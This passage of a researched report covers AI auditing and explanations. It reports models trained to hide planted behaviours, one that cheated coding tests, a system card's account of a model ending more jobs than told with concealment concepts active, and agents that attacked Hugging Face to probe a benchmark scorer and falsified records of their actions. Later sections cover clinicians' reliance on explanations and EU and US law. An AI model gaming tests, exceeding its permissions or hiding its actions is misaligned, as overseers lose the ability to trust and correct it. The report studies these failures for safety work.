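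Success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on the tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations with the stronger concealment method. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These rates determine how far an unsuccessful search should lower an auditor's estimate that the assistant has a hidden behaviour. Suppose she starts at 10%, and her search never reports a behaviour that isn't there. She can use the same formula as for an explanation that doesn't mention an influence, with the detection rate in place of the acknowledgement rate. With a detection rate of 58%, her estimate falls to 4.5%, but with the 22.2% from the hardest group, it falls only to 8%. The assumption about false reports is generous, because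 the benchmark counts an audit as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong, and a hospital would have to investigate all ten.

### Evidence that the agent fails to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use a tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the audits that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often had the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions avoid this problem because software generates the varied prompts, which explains how the same basic technique could succeed 35% of the time without assistance and more than 50% with it.

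A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

Finally, the agent may see the evidence but not realise what it means. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder listed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the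 agent mistook it for sycophancy.

A more capable agent or a human expert might close part of this gap. But a developer can't show that a tool is useful for audits just by showing that its output contains the answer. In the hospital case, an oracle's reply that mentions a drug manufacturer would help little if the auditor took that mention for a fact from the patient's file.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

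Researchers running an auditing game know which behaviour the audit should find because they planted it themselves, in a short burst of training aimed at that behaviour. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually over ordinary training.

Their own results support this worry. Assisted text completion found 87% of the behaviours that were planted using documents and hidden with the weaker concealment method. Those models had been trained on 40,000 documents describing their behaviour, and text completion can lead a model to write similar text. A hospital's assistant that had come to favour one manufacturer would probably not have been trained on any description of that tendency.

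In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) raise the separate objection that the training can damage the rest of the model. (A "model organism" is a model trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it.) They propose that a test model should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and write and compute much as the original model does. By their count, most earlier projects, including AuditBench, had reported little beyond whether the model showed the planted behaviour.

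Wang and colleagues checked 80 published models that hid a decision rule, such as when to buy a car. The original researchers had trained these models to answer only yes or no, and one example in the paper gave no reasons when asked to explain itself. An auditor could not tell from this whether the model was concealing its rule. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models to prefer one answer over another instead of imitating a given answer, much of the damage from the original training disappeared. The logit lens also improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage from training can therefore make a planted behaviour harder to find, although narrow training can also leave traces that make it easier to find.

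Another remedy is to mix the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

$$W=(1-m)\,W_{\text{original}}+m\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one example, the planted behaviour was as frequent at m = 0.8 as in the fully trained model, and became too rare only at 0.6 or below. As m fell, the model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning moved back towards those of the original model.

Wang and colleagues built a set of medical test models from Llama 3.1 8B. They planted three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, and giving Asian patients lower doses. They trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on what reasoning to write. An AI agent then audited 163 of these models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. White-box tools helped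 it find the racial bias, but steering worsened its results on the age bias.

Without white-box tools, the agent did much better when a model's written reasoning openly used the bias (a correlation of 0.79). The more realistic models were not consistently harder to audit. The Jacobian lens showed more relevant words in models with the racial bias when their medical accuracy was better, but fewer in models with the gender bias when their chat quality was better. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and their models answered exam questions, not questions about real patient files.

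Even the best of these models has a behaviour that someone planted deliberately. CHIVE studied behaviour that nobody had planted and found that tools for reading a model's internals did not help predict the effects of edits. Predicting those effects is a different task from searching for undisclosed behaviour, but the result is another reason not to expect the gains on planted behaviours to carry over to natural ones. A developer that reports an audit that found nothing could make the result more informative by using different methods to plant several behaviours in copies of the same model and reporting how many its auditors found.

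### Internal evidence in a system card

Before releasing a model, developers often publish a system card, a report on the model and its safety tests. The 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview includes a wide-ranging assessment of whether the model acts as Anthropic intends. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic introduced a required 24-hour round of these tests before making the model available in tools that let it take actions.

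The behavioural part of the assessment found actions that nobody had asked for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a case from the card in which an early version was told to end one evaluation job but ended several. Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity during actions of this kind. *Section 4a* reports that concepts such as breaking a rule, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them. The assessment found no coherent harmful goals but did not treat the remaining risk as negligible.

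A reader of the transcript alone might have attributed the extra shutdowns to carelessness. The internal evidence of an active concept of concealment makes that less likely, but the model could represent concealment because the situation suggests it, without acting on it. One of the tools was a copy of an earlier version of the model, trained to describe activations in words. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same outside summary, warns that the tool's descriptions may be made up, and says that Anthropic relied on concepts that recurred across many positions in the text.

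Steering gave stronger evidence about causes. When the researchers strengthened directions for positive emotions, the model took destructive actions more often, and strengthening directions for negative emotions made it take them less often. This shows that these directions influence the behaviour, though not that they caused it in any particular case.

In the later card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is "aware" that these actions are transgressive. A more cautious reading is that the model's activations contain information about the rule it is breaking. Outsiders can't repeat the analyses because they can't access the activations.

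### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was known, but the agents' motive was unclear. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research learned during six days at OpenAI.

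The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The first set of transcripts they received, about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. To check how complete the final set was, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random. They traced 99 to an agent in the set, so it is unlikely that many relevant agents were missing.

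METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers by other means, but believed, wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack, and an agent could have several:

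| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same model judged that about 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The 100 agents had all joined during the busiest hour, so they may not represent the roughly 700 that took part.

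Some evidence supports taking the agents' written reasoning seriously. They went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions, but a search of the transcripts found no sign that they shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer. Still, a chain of thought can leave out a cause, and the investigators couldn't test whether the agents' reasoning did. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so nobody could give it the scorer's code and see whether it still joined the attack.

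METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than it would be for a simpler incident. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It could also have misled them on purpose, although they saw no case of this. At least 96 transcripts also contained falsified records of actions. The ones they found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

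OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text before publication. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and editing decisions.

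The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address that cause. METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.

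## How explanations change what people accept

A clinician reads an explanation to decide whether to follow the advice, usually within minutes and without testing anything, while an auditor reads it to find out what caused the advice. To measure appropriate reliance, the hospital has to count how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Asking them how much they trust the assistant would measure only stated trust.

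In most of the experiments below, the explanation is the supporting text a model writes with its answer. These experiments measure how the text affects people, not whether it is faithful.

### Accepting more right and more wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional assistant, Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it linked to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once.

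| What the answer included | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 32.8% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 21.8% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 26.6% | 68.2% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 20.1% | 76.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

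The explanation alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5, so overall accuracy rose by only 3 points. By itself, the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance. But when the answers also had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong ones by almost 9 points.

Participants accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The overall figures also depend on Theta being right only half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, an explanation would raise accuracy from 63% to 72%. It would still lead people to accept more of the wrong answers, which a hospital would miss if it measured only accuracy.

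Participants rated Theta's justifications almost the same whether its answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51), so these ratings would not have revealed the problem either.

### Long explanations and false ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from an explanation how likely an answer is to be right. They showed 301 people answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and compared people's estimates with the probabilities the models themselves assigned to their answers. One of their measures, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into groups by confidence:

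$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\right|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in group m, conf is their average confidence and acc is the share that are right. Suppose someone gives 60 of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 36 of them (60%) are right. She gives the other 40 a 50% chance, and 20 of those are right. Her error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18.

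When people read the models' usual explanations, their estimates of how likely an answer was to be right had much larger errors than the models' own probabilities, and on multiple-choice questions people were mostly overconfident. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6 (0.5 is chance), compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

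An explanation can also make people believe something false. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw feedback from GPT-3 and could revise their ratings. Half received only a label, "true" or "false", and the others also received a reason. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

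A false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. For false headlines, explanations that did not logically support the label were 0.35 points less convincing.

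The trivia materials contain at least one mistake, though it doesn't affect the main results. The paper's example of an honest explanation describes an aircraft's black box as black, but flight recorders are orange. The researchers also chose the best of several generated explanations, so the experiment shows how persuasive someone trying to deceive could be, not how persuasive an average error is.

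### Physicians and lawyers

Professionals might be harder to mislead, since they can compare an explanation with what they know. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from an assistant called CORA, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

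Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. To separate good reliance from bad, Chanda and colleagues used two rates:

$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\text{changed to CORA's answer}}{\text{physician wrong at first, CORA right}}=\frac{110}{171}\approx 64\%$$

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\text{kept own answer}}{\text{physician right at first, CORA wrong}}=\frac{31}{48}\approx 65\%$$

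RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Both would be 100% if physicians relied on CORA perfectly. Both depended strongly on what the physicians thought of the citations:

| Physician's judgment | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
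| No passage supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Looking for support was sensible on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least two of three physicians found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the rest. The strategy failed when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. A passage can be about the right disease without establishing the claim, a problem also seen in the research agents' citations.

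The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused these changes. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined both to see support in a passage and to change her answer. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The 34.8% figure is based on only 23 decisions.

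Earlier studies of clinicians had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate this effect. It also describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

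There is much less evidence about lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys studies that measure false statements, errors in research tools, preferences between AI and human answers, and the checking of citations, but none that measure whether lawyers reject wrong advice. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Bad experiences may teach students to check, but students who check are also more likely to find invented citations. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit stories by people who used AI for legal problems. Most stories did not mention checking the advice, though some writers may have checked without saying so.

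### Why explanations reduce scrutiny

One proposed reason is that readers who lack time or expertise judge an explanation by how well it reads, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right. The results on length fit this account.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a displayed chain of thought resembles a person working through a problem, which makes the model seem able to reason. They argue that people then defer to the model if they also believe it knows more than they do. They want developers to stop having models give users reasons for their outputs. Their paper includes no experiment, but 9 of the 16 people interviewed for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* did take ChatGPT's explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it reached its answers.

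An explanation can also make checking seem unnecessary. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, but only 28% did if the answer had an explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Show me the evidence*, a study of 208 people who used an AI system to check public claims. Participants opened all the evidence documents 83% of the time without a written explanation, and 55% to 57% of the time with one.

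*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than solving the task alone. A stated dose is easier to check than to calculate. But to check a recommendation not to refer a patient, a clinician may have to work through the whole file herself, and an explanation saves her little of that work.

People may also accept an explanation because it confirms what they already believed. The experiment with Theta can't separate this from persuasion, because participants did not give an answer before seeing Theta's. Some who "accepted" a wrong answer would have chosen it anyway. Chanda and colleagues avoided the problem by recording each physician's first answer.

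### What helps people reject wrong answers

Links to sources reduced acceptance of Theta's wrong answers from 78% to 68%, even though participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for those who did not. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented sources might do harm, since some participants said links alone made an answer more credible.

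People check evidence more when it is close at hand. Warren and colleagues put it in the same window as the AI's verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In this setup, written explanations made no significant difference to reliance. Participants used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with one that justified the verdict and 32% with one that described the AI's uncertainty. The experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a difference of a few points. Participants could choose "do more research" without penalty, which a busy clinician can't always do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment as a chapter, so it isn't separate confirmation.

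Short extracts can be enough for simple questions. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had taken from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of these facts wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation by a language model. People with the paragraphs checked faster than those with the full article and were about as accurate. People with the explanation were also fast but missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer it was given, so the study tested a one-sided explanation. For complex answers, the researchers suggest sending people to the full text.

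Visible contradictions also help people reject wrong answers. In its explanation for the Brazil question, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these were short texts that anyone could check. A contradiction might be much harder to notice in a long medical explanation.

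Honest wording about uncertainty has a more limited effect. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" and analysed the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability. People's confidence became more accurate, but their answers did not. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, so recognising a doubtful one did not help them. A clinician who can order another test or ask a colleague might benefit more.

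A confidence score can also mislead. Warren and colleagues chose their examples so that high certainty was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones. Participants still used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low.

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). It used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools:

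| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so people with its explanations did considerably better than the AI alone. The physicians who used CORA did not do better than CORA. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, while a medical question also requires outside knowledge. The result counts against a general ban on explanations for users, but people still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

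Less evidence supports showing the arguments for and against each option, as Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed. Warren and colleagues tested uncertainty explanations that pointed out agreements and conflicts in the evidence, and some participants found these explanations confusing. Pafla and colleagues favour editable factors but did not test whether these help people reject wrong advice.

### Testing an explanation display

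The hospital can't take its error rates from these experiments, because the tasks were different and most of the models were older or smaller than current commercial ones. Before it shows explanations to clinicians, it can run its own experiment:

1. Collect patient files for which specialists have agreed on the right advice. Include real errors by the assistant, with the explanations it gave for them. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that the system did not flag, so the files should cover both.
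2. Assign clinicians at random to different displays. One group should see the advice without an explanation, and another could see the advice with the relevant passages. A group without the assistant would show whether it helps at all.
3. Record the final decision, the time taken and whether the clinician opened the evidence. Ask about trust and satisfaction afterwards, and report them separately.
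4. Decide in advance how much extra acceptance of wrong advice would rule out a display.
5. Report results for right and wrong advice separately, and look at individual cases in which a clinician gave up a right decision.

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the advice makes it possible to calculate RAIR and RSR. But *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first also reduces over-reliance, so the test would make the display look safer than it is if the hospital doesn't require this step in daily use. Deciding first didn't fully prevent over-reliance in Chanda and colleagues' study, where all the physicians did so but still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

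The more wrong recommendations the test includes, the smaller the differences it can detect. By the same formula as for counterfactual tests, the hospital needs about 353 decisions on wrong advice for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40%. If each clinician reviews 16 files and the advice is wrong in five of them, the hospital needs at least 71 clinicians per display, and more in practice because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike. A single hospital may have to run the test together with others. Errors will be more common in the test than on the ward, which may make clinicians more alert.

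Suppose the assistant is right for 90% of patients, and the explanation raises acceptance of its right advice from 80% to 88% and of its wrong advice from 30% to 40%. For every 1,000 patients, clinicians would then follow right advice in 72 more cases and wrong advice in 10 more. Accuracy would improve. But if those 10 patients missed an urgent referral and most of the 72 only avoided an unnecessary appointment, the hospital could reasonably show the guideline passages instead.

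## What medicine, credit and employment require

A hospital has duties to patients, regulators and courts. The rules for medicine, credit and employment contain four requirements that people often merge into one demand for "explainability": documentation of the system, reasons for one decision, the ability to contest that decision, and evidence that a control works. A control is any safeguard, such as a clinician's review of every recommendation. A vendor with 200 pages of documentation may still be unable to explain why its assistant advised against referring one patient.

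| Demand | Methods that can serve it | What they can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of the system | Test results, logs, and findings about the model in general with their error rates | The reason for any single output |
| Reasons for one decision | Contributive attribution and counterfactual tests on the person's own file, or the formula itself if people can read it | Certainty about one randomly sampled answer |
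| Ability to contest the decision | Counterfactual tests that identify facts the person could correct or dispute | A reviewer with the power to change the decision |
| Evidence that a control works | Experiments that measure errors with and without the control | Proof that the control will work after an update |

A model's stated reasons can suggest what to test for any of these purposes, but they are not enough on their own for any of them. Interpretations of its activations can support documentation and help developers find faults, but they are currently too uncertain to be the only explanation a person receives for a refusal.

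### Documentation and oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and AI in certain products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act's transparency rules address concerns about opacity and complexity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*.

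Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which gives investigators the logs they need to reconstruct an output. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that use a system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as maintenance and the use of logs. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override its output.

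None of the three articles prescribes a particular explanation method. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, treats explainability techniques as one way to meet Article 13. A provider that uses one still needs evidence that its explanations are faithful, because unfaithful explanations could lead deployers to misinterpret the output.

These duties do not yet apply in late 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for Annex III systems, including those for employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028.

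The European Commission's *Article 86* gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

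The start date of this right is less clear. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A rejected loan applicant could therefore find support in the wording for arguing that she already has the right, and the bank could find support for replying that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

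The hospital's patient may have no right to an explanation even after 2027. Annex III covers emergency triage and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare services, but a referral assistant might count as high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk for that reason alone.

### Automated decisions and the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

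In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment in case C-203/22, reproduced by BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had apparently led to the refusal, so the explanation sounded plausible but may not have been faithful.

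The Austrian court's expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the applicant's data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these disclosures. The Court of Justice did not require all this. It held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. However complex its system, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.

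The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Counterfactual tests supply this information. The words "actually applied" also suggest that a model's stated reasons should not be accepted without testing. But the case concerned a credit profile, and a language model may give different answers to the same file. A lender using a language model might have to report that a longer credit history raised approvals from 20 to 70 of 100 runs, and the Court did not consider whether that explanation would be enough.

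If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court rejected Austria's general rule that trade secrets override a person's right of access. An authority may therefore be able to examine material that a vendor withholds from its customers.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it probably doesn't apply if a clinician makes a real decision after reading an AI assistant's advice. But in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. How often staff depart from a system's advice is therefore useful evidence of whether they genuinely review it.

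AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published the view that Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only certain high-risk systems. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, but it doesn't require a decision to be solely automated. It could therefore help the many people whose loan or job application a human rejects based on a model's output.

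### Inferred and false personal data

The GDPR protects conclusions about a person as well as facts she has supplied. In C-203/22, the Court restated that the GDPR's rules on informing people also cover personal data that an organisation generates itself. If the hospital stores the conclusion that a patient has a low income, she can ask to see it and have it corrected. In an earlier case, C-184/20, the Court held that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation gets the stronger protection given to sensitive data. By the same reasoning, an inferred pregnancy would probably count as health data.

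These rights are hard to exercise when the inference exists only in a model's activations while it writes an answer, because the hospital may have no record to show the patient.

False statements raise a similar difficulty, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. In March 2025, the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The same answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes does not make false personal data lawful.

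The complaint is an allegation and doesn't establish what the law requires of a model's weights, but it illustrates the difference between hiding an error and removing its cause. If a developer blocks answers about one person or lets the model search the web, the false statement may disappear. The developer would need further tests to show that the model no longer produces it when the block or the search is off.

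### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. A lender must either supply them or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and states that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The duty applies whatever technology the lender uses.

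The commentary suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed. Suppose a lender requires 70 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 28 | 29 | 1 |
| Length of credit history | 9 | 24 | 15 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 49 | 73 | 24 |

The main reasons would be her credit history and her debt. Improving only her credit history to the average would give her 64 points, and the lender would still refuse her. Improving both would give her 72 points and a loan. An accurate list of reasons is therefore not always good advice on what to change, as Arunkumar V found with housing applications. The commentary doesn't require lenders to state how a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can just write "length of credit history".

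A language model that reads a credit application doesn't assign points that the lender can compare. If it recommends a refusal, the lender needs counterfactual tests of the factors the model mentions and those it omits, such as the applicant's religion in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. A lender that copied the model's explanations into its refusal letters would risk giving false reasons and concealing discrimination. The lender could avoid much of this testing by using the readable points system for the decision and the language model only to help staff gather documents.

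### Banks and their models

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance covers model development, validation, monitoring and products from outside vendors. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

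American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks must now sort out many AI risks themselves. That criticism is fair, but banks must still give applicants accurate reasons even though the guidance excludes language models. They can also voluntarily apply the guidance's methods to language models, for example by comparing a model's predictions with what later happened.

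Some finance researchers have begun to examine models' internal activity. In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024) studied the attention patterns of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, as it checked for possible violations of fair-lending laws. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), who work at Barclays, applied readings of internal activity to trading strategies, the tone of financial text, bias and false statements. They believed theirs was the first such application in finance, though Golgoon and colleagues had published related work the year before. Tatsat and Shater also acknowledged that banks had not yet widely adopted these methods.

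*Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast from October 2026, covers the two Barclays researchers' method for monitoring AI. Monitoring is a more realistic use of internal readings than explaining a refusal to a customer. Readings that flag unusual activity can be useful even when some flags are wrong, provided staff investigate them, whereas a customer given a false reason has no comparable way to check it. None of this work is evidence that a lender can use internal readings to meet its legal duty to give reasons.

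### Clinicians who review a recommendation

US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information, but it must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must also make recommendations to a health professional and let them independently review the basis for each one, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept this framework when it revised its guidance in January 2026.

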